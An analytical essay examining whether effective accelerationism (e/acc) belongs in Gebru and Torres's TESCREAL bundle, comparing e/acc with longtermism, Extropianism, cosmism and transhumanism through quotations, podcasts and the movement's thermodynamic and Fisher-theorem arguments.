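# Whether effective accelerationism belongs in the TESCREAL bundle

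## What are the TESCREAL bundle and effective accelerationism?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023. They see the seven as one "bundle" that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

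Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation. They call people who fear AGI or want to slow its development "doomers" and "decels".

No letter of TESCREAL stands for e/acc, but Torres argued in December 2023 that e/acc is a variant of the same movement and that its quarrel with effective altruism is a family dispute. In the transcript of a 2023 event, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru remarks that "we might have to include the new EACC thing", and Torres answers that the acronym may have to get "even clunkier". Their April 2024 paper kept the same seven ideologies, as did Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*.

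### The seven ideologies

Torres defined all seven in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Most of the dates below come from Globaia's guide to the later paper.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, with far longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps new senses. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957, and an organized movement followed in the late 1980s.
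- Extropianism was the first organized form of transhumanism, and a libertarian one. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. "Extropy" is the imagined opposite of entropy: intelligence, order and vitality that grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism expects a "Singularity", a moment when technology changes faster than people can comprehend, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. Ray Kurzweil, who wrote the bestseller on the subject, predicts it for 2045.
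- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading to the stars and eventually re-engineering space and time.
- Rationalism, with a capital R, is the outlook of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, with the help of probability theory and the study of bias, and many of them concluded that AI is the problem most worth working on.
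- Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It began with global poverty, and much of its attention later moved to AI.
- Longtermism, which came out of EA, counts effects on the far future among the most important considerations in ethics. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. With numbers like that, a minute cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) can outweigh almost any good done today.

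There is little dispute about what these words mean. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan rejects the grouping but describes transhumanism in nearly the same terms as Torres, even using the same example of echolocation as a new sense.

The seven ideologies overlap. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism", and says Extropianism is mostly defunct. The overlap matters when someone counts how many of the ideologies a person holds.

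### What the First Monday paper argues

Gebru and Torres had a draft of "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" by early 2023, and the journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they start by arguing that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They then ask why the field so often treats building AGI as a goal beyond question.

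The paper traces the values behind the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and says the eugenicists' prejudices (racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism, sexism) remain widespread in the movement to build it. According to the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the result is systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

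At the Truthdig event, Torres traced transhumanism back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change whole populations over many generations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and others to have fewer. Some went further and proposed transhumanism, the idea that humanity might leave its present form behind rather than stop at the best possible human stock. Huxley, who named it, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. From the 1970s on, genetic engineering and then the prospect of nanotechnology and AI offered a way to alter individuals directly instead, by their own choice. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", though Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

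Goertzel connects this to AGI. He co-wrote the first book on the subject and wanted to build what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru said this discovery surprised her. She had come to the project for the eugenics angle and expected the connection to be indirect, but Goertzel's writings convinced her that it was direct. On the later funding, Torres points out that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two existential-risk institutes, was an early investor in DeepMind, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, all of whom Torres or the paper connects with the bundle, helped start OpenAI.

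The genealogy is fairly solid, because Huxley did hold that office and Goertzel did write those books. The claim that eugenic attitudes are still widespread is harder to establish. Globaia lists the paper's main evidence. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In 2002, Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, in a list of existential risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric for scoring people that took off points for an IQ below 120. This evidence is damaging, but it concerns particular people and one trial scheme, so it cannot show how common such attitudes are among the thousands who now work on AI. The paper's claim is also narrower than some readers assume. By Globaia's account, the paper accepts that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these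 ideologies, and it is about what drives the AI race rather than what each participant believes.

### Why one bundle, and who counts as a member

Torres proposed the acronym, partly to avoid repetition. Each mention of Bostrom in the draft had required an explanation that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian in the 1990s, expected the Singularity, was a close colleague of Goertzel, had strong ties to the Rationalists and to EA, and had helped found longtermism.

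Bostrom's career is also the best single argument for the grouping. In the June Truthdig article, Torres generalizes from cases like his, arguing that the people who shaped one of these ideologies often shaped several others and that the communities around them have always overlapped. Each ideology also grew out of earlier ones, and Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, where towns have run together until nobody can find the borders. Torres adds that the ideologies all descend from eugenics. Above all, Torres argues, they share a vision of the future in which advanced technology brings abundance and immortality, trillions of "posthumans" settle the universe, and superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to get there.

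Some of these reasons might apply to a movement when others don't. It might share the picture of the future but have no connection with eugenics, or share members with EA but have no interest in space. Gebru and Torres do not quite agree on what the seven ideologies have in common. At the event, Gebru suggested that transhumanism belongs to the first four letters, and that the "REAL" part need not be transhumanist. She saw utilitarian maximizing in all seven, meaning that they pick a quantity of value and try to get as much of it as possible. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

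The term for a member, "TESCREAList", is defined even more loosely. Early in the June article, it means "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", but much further down it means "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The first definition requires endorsing at least four of the seven ideologies, while the second requires only a link to two. Every Extropian meets the second definition, since Extropianism is a kind of transhumanism, and so does any longtermist who came up through EA. The article calls Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a TESCREAList, though it connects him with only one of the seven, EA.

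Six months before Torres wrote about e/acc at length, the article also described "AI doomers" and "AI accelerationists" as camps within a single worldview, with moderates between them. According to the article, the camps differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres later summarized the movement's conclusion as a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. A movement with both aims could easily split over whether to emphasize speed or control.

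### Where e/acc came from

The earliest known record of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four people who used only their Twitter handles: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The same month, "Beff Jezos" announced the movement in a tweet, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes reactions ranging from enthusiasm to bafflement. Gebru commented that "their fanaticism + god complex is exhausting".

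E/acc is slightly older than the acronym TESCREAL, which leaves it out, but few people outside Twitter had heard of it in early 2023, when Gebru and Torres were drafting their paper. It became better known within the year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their profiles, and several newspapers read Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 as a statement of the movement's views. In December, *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine had a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of the two voices, and it said that naming him was in the public interest.

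Andreessen also described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. This is weak evidence of his views, because people sometimes put their critics' insults in their profiles for fun, and the label does not show which of the seven ideologies he accepts.

The movement's name plays on effective altruism (EA), and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a November 2024 paper, calls the movement a "counterpoint" to EA. The name also draws on accelerationism, an older line of thought whose best-known proponent is the philosopher Nick Land. The movement disagrees with EA most sharply about how dangerous AGI is. In a December 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". Many supporters add that if there were a risk, a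 market full of competing AGIs would handle it better than a government could.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Most technology enthusiasts argue from benefits such as cures, wealth and cheap energy. E/acc's founders do too, but they base their case on an argument from physics.

1. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls on average. Energy spreads out and becomes less able to do work.
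2. Living things speed this up. They keep their own bodies in order by taking in concentrated energy and giving it off as waste heat. Here the founders lean on the physicist Jeremy England, whose theory of the origin of life says that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself so as to dissipate more of it.
3. Intelligence and markets do the same on a larger scale, because they keep finding new sources of energy and new uses for it. The movement calls the combined force of technology and capital "technocapital".
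4. Civilization should therefore go along with the process and use more and more energy. Verdon's phrase for this is climbing the "Kardashev gradient".
5. AGI is the most powerful means of climbing, so people should build it quickly and governments should keep out of the way.

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned it into a formula, $K = (\log_{10} P - 6)/10$, where $P$ is power in watts. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which gives a $K$ of about 0.73. Reaching 1 would take about 500 times as much power, and reaching 2 would take ten billion times as much as reaching 1.

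Step 4 is the problem, because steps 1 to 3 describe what happens and step 4 is about what people should do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. Here the premise would have to be that people ought to help along whatever the universe tends to do. E/acc writers try to supply it by speaking of the "will of the universe". But the second law is a statistical regularity that holds whatever anyone decides. It would hold just as well if a civilization stagnated as if it spread across the galaxy, and a star burns its fuel at the same rate whether or not anybody collects the light. If the founders prefer the universe with people or machines in it, they must value life or intelligence for some reason other than entropy, and the argument would have to rest on that reason.

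A second difficulty is the e/acc manifesto's claim that the "engine" of technocapital "cannot be stopped". Obsolete's *human level ai is not inevitable* replies that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped those choices before. The manifesto's claim is also hard to reconcile with having a movement, since nobody needs to campaign for what will happen anyway. An accelerationist can make the weaker, consistent claim that the direction is fixed and only the speed is open, but then physics no longer settles whether faster is better.

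Extropianism and effective accelerationism give much the same practical advice, favoring growth without limit, free markets, and little government interference. Although the Extropians named themselves after the opposite of entropy and effective accelerationism favors increasing it, the two positions are physically compatible because a living thing maintains its own order by pushing entropy out into its surroundings.

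## Why does Torres class effective accelerationism with effective altruism?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Many journalists explained the episode as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow the work on AGI, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up. Torres responded to this account in a Truthdig article that December. Torres accepts that the two camps disagree, but says that they want nearly the same future and that their quarrel is a "family dispute".

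The comparison applies to only part of EA. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI, so Torres says "longtermism" would be a more accurate name for e/acc's opponents.

### What the two camps disagree about

The largest disagreement in the article is about risk. Verdon dismisses the danger from AGI, while many longtermists think an AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone by default, and that research on preventing this lags behind research on making AI more capable. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* from the same month, Torres traces much of the disagreement to one step in the longtermists' argument, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would improve itself because it would see that more intelligence helps with almost any goal. Each improvement would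 make the next one easier, and within weeks or even minutes the system could be far beyond human control. Accelerationists find this rapid self-improvement implausible, and many reject the rest of the argument along with it.

The camps also disagree about government. Torres explains the longtermist position by citing Bostrom, who calls protection from existential risk a global public good that extends across generations. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and most of the beneficiaries have not been born. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, so the state has a reason to step in. Accelerationists would rely on competing AGIs to stop a dangerous one, which is why they want developers to release their systems openly. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument that good guys with guns stop bad guys with guns.

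Longtermists want to maximize moral value, perhaps the total amount of pleasurable experience, while effective accelerationists want to maximize energy use. Torres considers this a small difference, because a civilization with more energy could run a larger number of happy digital people.

Torres is inconsistent about which disagreement between the camps matters most. On the podcast, Torres first says it is the role of government, and later returns to risk. Which one matters most affects how well the family comparison works. If the camps differ only about how dangerous AGI is, evidence could in principle reconcile them, but a libertarian might oppose regulation whatever the evidence showed.

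### What e/acc shares with longtermism

Torres's main evidence is a set of parallel quotations from longtermists and effective accelerationists. The longtermist quotations come mostly from Bostrom and two founders of EA, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The others come from Verdon and his colleagues.

| Subject | Longtermists | E/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Space | MacAskill sees "a moral case for space settlement" | Humanity should "spread beyond the Earth" |
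| Population | MacAskill thinks a civilization twice as large is twice as good, if its people are well-off enough | Governments should adopt "pro-population growth policies" |
| Stagnation | MacAskill thinks it could raise the risk of extinction and permanent collapse | "Stagnation is far more dangerous than growth" |
| Consciousness | Bostrom counts the replacement of people by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe | The aim is to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars" |
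| Dangerous technology | Ord expects risk to rise with each century of technological progress | Progress makes it "easier to extinguish all conscious life" |

The agreement about consciousness helps Torres's argument most. Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness "the absolute worst outcome", whereas someone who cared only about energy would not mind a galaxy full of unfeeling machines, as long as they used enough power. E/acc's founders could not derive their values from physics alone, and longtermists value consciousness too. Maximizing energy therefore differs less from maximizing moral value than it first appears.

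The agreement about population is looser. MacAskill says that a bigger civilization is better only if its people have good enough lives. Verdon and his colleagues mention "human flourishing" as a result they expect from growth, not as a condition for it. But MacAskill also worries about falling birth rates, and an accelerationist could agree with his suggestion that AGI could be a remedy, since companies could then add researchers as easily as they now make more iPhones.

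Torres also argues that longtermists want to climb the Kardashev scale. In an appendix to his book *The Precipice*, Ord adds a fourth type of civilization to the usual three, one that uses the energy of the entire universe. He says that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly 10,000 times less than the full capacity of the planet, and that a type 4 civilization would have $4 \times 10^{46}$ watts. The ratio is

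$$\frac{4 \times 10^{46}}{1.2 \times 10^{13}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{33},$$

or about 111 doublings. In Sagan's formula, $K$ would rise from 0.71 to 4.06, so Ord's new type falls almost exactly where the formula would put it. (Ord's planetary capacity is about ten times Sagan's threshold for type 1, which is why he gets a factor of 10,000 for the first step and Sagan's formula gives only several hundred.)

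These figures show how large a civilization Ord thinks is physically possible, but not that he thinks people ought to build one. Torres adds that claim, saying that leading longtermists would consider harnessing this energy a key part of humanity's "long-term potential". MacAskill provides better evidence because he explicitly argues that people should settle space.

The size of the future they hope for also helps explain why people with such similar hopes disagree so bitterly. If a civilization on this scale would last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that future. A ten-year pause in AI development would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. An accelerationist who wants the same future has to believe either that a pause would reduce the risk by less than that, or that the pause would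 be dangerous. Verdon seems to believe both, since he sees almost no risk to reduce and calls deceleration "the real killer".

Changing only their estimate of the risk from AGI could turn an accelerationist into a doomer, and Torres gives Yudkowsky as an example. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to accelerate the development of AI. He later decided that AGI would probably kill everyone, and he became the best-known doomer. His change of position is stronger evidence that the two views are related than any of the parallel quotations, because he kept much of his picture of the future.

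### The other letters

Extropianism is the closest match among the older ideologies, and it shares more with effective accelerationism than a faith in free markets. The Extropians proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding whether to develop a technology must count the harm of *not* developing it. Torres finds the same idea in Andreessen's manifesto, where he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But people who aren't Extropians also count the harm of delay, as critics of slow drug approval often do.

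Verdon also named his company Extropic. On Tech Won't Save Us, Torres notes that the Extropians popularized the word "extropy", though they did not invent it. The name makes it likely that Verdon knew of the Extropians, but does not show how much he took from them.

Torres links e/acc to singularitarianism through the "technocapital singularity", which e/acc's founders define as the "asymptotic limit" of extracting free energy and turning it into utility on ever larger scales. Kurzweil's Singularity also leads to intelligence spreading through space, until the universe "wakes up". Verdon has said he is "bullish" on combining humans with machines and has called this the "transhumanist path forward", though e/acc's founders elsewhere contrast their movement with transhumanism. The "technocapital" half of the phrase has another source, Nick Land, whose accelerationism is not one of the seven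 ideologies. Molly White points out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that Andreessen credits "techno-capital machine" to Land.

Something similar is true of cosmism. Verdon says that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework". Torres quotes this as evidence of kinship, and it is, though "pinches" suggests that cosmism is a small part of e/acc. Giulio Prisco's view is better evidence because he is a cosmist himself and had no reason to use the comparison as an insult. He wrote that extropy, futurism and cosmism are related in spirit and guessed that e/acc was "a new instance of that common spirit".

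Torres says that e/acc is closely aligned with every ideology in the bundle, but makes no separate case for Rationalism in the article. E/acc's founders like to argue from "first principles", but so do many people with no connection to Rationalism.

The similarities between e/acc's language and EA's are even weaker evidence. Verdon explains "effective" as finding the actions with "the highest impact" on the growth of civilization, which sounds like EA's website. He also calls e/acc a kind of "emergent altruism" that works from the bottom up through markets. But the movement's name is a play on EA's, and people who parody a group use its words whether or not they share its beliefs.

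### An inch apart on the map

Torres asks readers to imagine a five-by-five-foot map of ideologies. Torres places e/acc and EA about an inch apart, so close that from five steps back they seem to be in the same place. AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, is about three feet from both.

Torres classes effective accelerationism (e/acc) with effective altruism because their visions of the far future are similar. Grouping people by what they want governments to do about AI would give a different result. Longtermists and AI ethicists would both favor regulation, although they worry about different harms, while e/acc opposes it. Accelerationists group people this way when they call all their opponents "decels". Torres objects on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that the word covers both Yudkowsky and Gebru, who have very little in common.

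The article also describes both camps as libertarian and pro-capitalist. Torres says that many longtermists oppose regulating nearly everything except AGI and a few other dangerous technologies, and a couple of prominent people on the cautious side have said or joked as much about themselves. On the podcast, though, Torres acknowledges that EA leans somewhat left in its own surveys, while e/acc leans right, so the political gap between them seems larger than the article suggests.

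According to Torres, neither "e/acc" nor "doomer" has a letter in the acronym because both names stand for variants of the TESCREAL movement.

This explanation is not quite enough, because Torres also calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variants of transhumanism, and each of those has its own letter in the acronym. Torres gives a better reason on the podcast when explaining the C, which stands for cosmism. Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", so leaving out cosmism would have omitted part of the history of the AGI race. E/acc began in 2022, when that race was well under way, so it may have encouraged the participants but cannot have started the race.

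### The missing link to eugenics

Descent from eugenics is central to Gebru and Torres's joint account of the bundle, but the word "eugenics" does not appear in Torres's December article. Torres does say that e/acc belongs to a tradition with "roots in transhumanism". A reader could connect this to eugenics, since eugenicists proposed transhumanism and transhumanists founded Extropianism, but e/acc's link to Extropianism is only a resemblance. Torres says that the older ideologies shaped e/acc "in many ways", but supports this mostly with shared doctrine and borrowed words. Torres does not place Verdon on the Extropian mailing list or in the institutions that connected people like Bostrom to several ideologies at once.

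Eugenic ideas may also have reached effective accelerationism through Nick Land. Paris Marx, who hosts Tech Won't Save Us, said during the interview that Land supports racist and eugenic ideas and that Andreessen's manifesto names him as an influence. White makes the same point in a footnote. Torres replied by discussing Land's far-right politics, not eugenics. Torres added that Verdon had called himself aligned with Land but had apparently not known Land's work until he was writing the e/acc manifesto. Even if Land's views on eugenics influenced e/acc, that would not show that the movement inherited anything from Huxley.

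The claim about e/acc is therefore mainly about resemblance, and it could be correct even if e/acc had no eugenic ancestry. The joint paper's historical evidence concerns other people and earlier movements, so it does not apply to Verdon just because Torres has called e/acc a variant.

*Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026) says that eugenics was a normal application of science in the early twentieth century, and that association with it is too widespread to work "as a simple taint". If that is right, Torres loses little by leaving eugenics out. But it also weakens the joint paper, because an ancestry shared by so much modern science cannot do much to distinguish seven ideologies.

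The joint paper includes one prominent accelerationist, Andreessen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary lists him among the billionaires who subscribe to the bundle's ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future". Under that wording, a person can be included for sharing the vision alone, and Torres includes e/acc on the same basis.

### Gebru on accelerationists

Gebru's fullest remarks on the subject come from a podcast by her institute, DAIR, recorded on April 1, 2024, in which she and her colleague Alex Hanna read Andreessen's manifesto aloud. Gebru said that its talk of boundless expansion sounded "exactly like the extropians", and she wondered whether effective accelerationists would have bothered with a new name if they had known about the extropians. Verdon at least knew the word, since he named his company Extropic. She called the manifesto part of a "family infight"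 and predicted that the two sides would eventually make up over millions of dollars.

Gebru and Torres use the same image, but Gebru puts more weight on how people behave. At the 2023 Truthdig event, she called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" and used Musk as her example. He warned about AI after Google bought DeepMind, then helped start OpenAI. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause and then announced another AI company, xAI. Gebru thinks he was consistent, because he predicts disaster whenever someone else controls the leading company. On the podcast she said Bostrom and Yudkowsky also "cycle between utopia and apocalypse".

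Musk's record fits her account, but competitive motives would explain it just as well, without any ideology. Yudkowsky's record does not fit a cycle. He moved from hope to alarm in the early 2000s, according to Torres, speaking at the same event, and by 2023 he was calling for a ban.

Gebru also connected the manifesto to pronatalism, the campaign for higher birth rates, which she places in the bundle. Andreessen writes that developed societies are losing population, and Gebru and Hanna interpreted this as an echo of the "great replacement" theory, a racist conspiracy theory about white people being displaced. This is the closest either Gebru or Torres comes to linking accelerationists to eugenics. But Andreessen writes that the decline is happening "across cultures" and that the total human population may be shrinking, so their reading depends on what they think he meant.

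In the same conversation, Gebru compared Andreessen's charge of "murder" with the longtermist concern for digital people who might never exist. Hanna pointed out that he was talking about people who could die soon for lack of AI, and Gebru settled on calling the two arguments cousins. That seems fair, and it puts Andreessen closer to the Extropians than to the longtermists.

Gebru's institute, DAIR, has also endorsed Torres's account. On its page about the bundle, DAIR answers the question "What is effective accelerationism?" by linking to the December article and quoting the line that the camps' visions are "more or less identical".

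According to a brief account in Blockchain.News, *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), Gebru criticized Senator Bernie Sanders in May 2026 for adopting the doomers' views. She argued that calling AI either a god or a devil advertises the companies. Sanders fits the family image poorly. He can fear superintelligent AI without wanting anyone to settle the galaxy, so the apocalyptic view evidently spreads without the utopian one.

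### Critics who reached similar conclusions

In January 2024 Ethan Zuckerman used the TESCREAL bundle to explain both AI doomers and accelerationists in *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, a column in the British magazine *Prospect*. He thinks both camps sincerely believe they are acting for countless future people, and he recommends humility because people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience. He also says both camps draw attention away from whom AI systems include and exclude. His example is a collection of text from 15 million websites, used to train AI models, that a *Washington Post* analysis found relied heavily on American and British sources. Zuckerman takes his account of the bundle from Torres, so his column shows that another critic found the idea useful but does not independently confirm it.

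White's essay is more independent, since she never uses the acronym. Writing soon after Altman's return, she concluded that EA and e/acc "share much in common". She argues that people can use either philosophy to justify almost anything they already wanted to do, such as taking a lucrative job or fighting regulation. Both also suit people who are getting rich. She adds that both assume a very powerful AGI is close, which leaves little room to discuss the harm AI does now. Her reasons have little to do with space or the Kardashev scale.

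White's argument doesn't depend on Torres being right about the shared utopia, but it is weaker evidence that the two movements are related. Many unrelated doctrines have served as excuses for the wealthy, and people with no tie to either movement can come to expect powerful AI just by watching the technology improve. Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, is closer to Torres. He compares the conflict between e/acc and the doomers to a religious schism, which implies that both sides once belonged to the same church.

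## How did each camp reject kinship with the other?

The two camps mostly describe each other as opponents. E/acc's founders portray effective altruists as planners who want to run other people's lives, and some writers close to EA think Verdon would accept the end of humanity. But people on both sides have made remarks that support Torres's view that the camps are related, sometimes in the same conversation.

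### A name that began as a joke

Verdon and his friends named their movement to annoy effective altruists. He described its origins in March 2023, while still anonymous, in a live Twitter conversation with Andreessen and others. According to the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders met in late-night audio chats and bonded over mocking EA and AI safety. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Verdon said.

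The joke had serious motives. His co-founder bayeslord had been worrying about a 2019 paper by Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, it recommends a world government with universal surveillance and predictive policing. Bostrom makes the more guarded claim that civilization might need such measures if some invention made it very easy to destroy. Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence at the time, and bayeslord feared that people with these ideas would soon have the money to act on them.

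Verdon gave a more personal reason, which was that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky. He said he wanted to offer them something optimistic. If so, e/acc was competing for the Rationalists' readers from the start, as a breakaway group would.

In the same conversation, Andreessen objected on political grounds to the idea of a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilization and impose it through the state. He compared this to communism. His manifesto that October listed "existential risk" among the "enemies". In Truthdig, Torres replies that Andreessen worries about existential risk as much as longtermists do, though he sees decels as the source of the danger. That comparison holds if Andreessen thinks regulation could end progress permanently, but a longtermist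 would consider a mere delay a setback rather than an existential risk.

Wikipedia's *Marc Andreessen* records that his profile included the word "TESCREAList", but not whether he was accepting the label or making fun of it, so the profile doesn't settle the matter.

### Markets against planners

Verdon also objects to effective altruists' methods. He thinks they would have a small group decide what is good and then steer everyone towards it. His alternative is "emergent altruism", the idea that competition turns self-interest into benefits for other people and puts economic power "in the hands of the meek".

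He supports this with a result from evolutionary biology. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. In a simple version, competitor $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the market and grows at a rate $w_i$, so the average growth rate is $\bar w = \sum_i p_i w_i$. Each share changes at the rate $p_i(w_i - \bar w)$, because competitors that grow faster than average gain ground. The average therefore changes at the rate

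$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(w_i - \bar w) = \operatorname{Var}(w).$$

Suppose that two AI companies are the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other doesn't grow at all. Average growth is 5% and the variance is 0.0025, so average growth at first rises by a quarter of a percentage point per year as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. If a regulator made the two companies identical, this increase would stop.

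The formula assumes that failures stay separate, as when a bad company shrinks and the others carry on. Doomers fear a failure that would kill everyone and leave nothing to select from. The physicist Steve Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of his podcast Manifold recorded at the Manifest conference in Berkeley and online by early July 2026. Hsu suggested that doomers would accept as much variance as possible, provided that the risk of disaster for humans stayed low. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because the same rare extremes produce the great inventions. Fisher's theorem does not imply this. A hospital can ban one dangerous drug without ending medical research, and the two camps disagree about whether AGI is like that drug.

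So far this is a dispute about means, and Verdon more or less agreed in a 2023 interview that Torres quotes. "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things," he said, because both care about civilization and "the benefit of all". He added that the two movements optimize for different things, and that people shouldn't obsess over fictitious stories of doom.

Verdon explained the difference at more length that December, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said both sides are trying to do good but disagree about the "loss function", the number an optimizing program tries to minimize. Effective altruists, he said, count pleasure and suffering. He thinks this leads them to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp, and could end with people wired up to feel good while they waste away. He prefers to measure energy because it is objective and hard to game.

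Both halves of this contrast are open to doubt. A civilization could game an energy target by burning fuel for no purpose. And EA doesn't require anyone to maximize pleasure. Verdon partly conceded this in 2026, when he told Hsu he didn't know whether all effective altruists held that view.

Verdon was harsher about EA as an institution. He told Fridman that its community was healthy early on but then acquired money and influence over AI companies. Doing good, he said, had been "the perfect cover" for this. He still praised the attempt to do good from first principles.

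### Are transhumanists attached to biology?

In their 2022 text, e/acc's founders also distance themselves from transhumanism, saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, "in contrast to transhumanism". Writing as Beff, Verdon calls himself a "post-humanist", and the text compares a strict focus on transhumanism to the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth.

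Torres replies that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either. Many would be happy for people to live as software, or for wholly artificial beings to succeed humanity. Longtermists have made similar statements. Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and Bostrom says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology could itself be an existential catastrophe.

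Torres is right about what transhumanists believe, and Verdon's remarks make the contrast seem even weaker. In the March 2023 conversation he described his outlook before e/acc as having a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent". When one of Hsu's colleagues asked in 2026 whether he would upload himself, he said "absolutely", and he spoke warmly of using AI to redesign human genes. Prisco, the cosmist who saw e/acc as an instance of an older spirit, is also comfortable with the connection. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, he says the movement is about "all the things we used to discuss" on the Extropian mailing lists, including mind uploading.

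Verdon's views on death separate him from transhumanism more clearly than the remark about biology does, though they are only one founder's opinion. Torres includes immortality in the future they attribute to the whole bundle. Verdon told Fridman that he wants longer lives but is "for death", because a king who never died would stop the system from adapting. In 2026 he again said that neither his body nor a copy of his mind needs to live forever. Many transhumanists want to become posthuman themselves, whereas Verdon seems content for someone or something else to do so.

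### In favor of everything except AGI

Torres quotes two doomers who describe themselves as accelerationists with exceptions. Someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, answered that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer.'" Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI.

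Torres reads these posts as admissions of kinship. If doomers and accelerationists share a general rule (build technology quickly and keep the government out of it) and disagree about one exception, they look like members of the same movement. Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI fits this reading.

Bensinger and Shear could reply that the two sides' disagreement about AGI matters more than their agreement about almost every other technology, because far more is at stake. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone may agree with Verdon about nuclear power, supersonic aircraft and gene therapy, but would expect nobody to survive to benefit from them if Verdon gets his way on AGI. Torres can accept this, having said that family disputes can be vicious. The posts are also narrower than Torres's claim, because they concern technology and regulation, which plenty of economists could have written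 about in similar terms, and don't mention galaxies or digital people.

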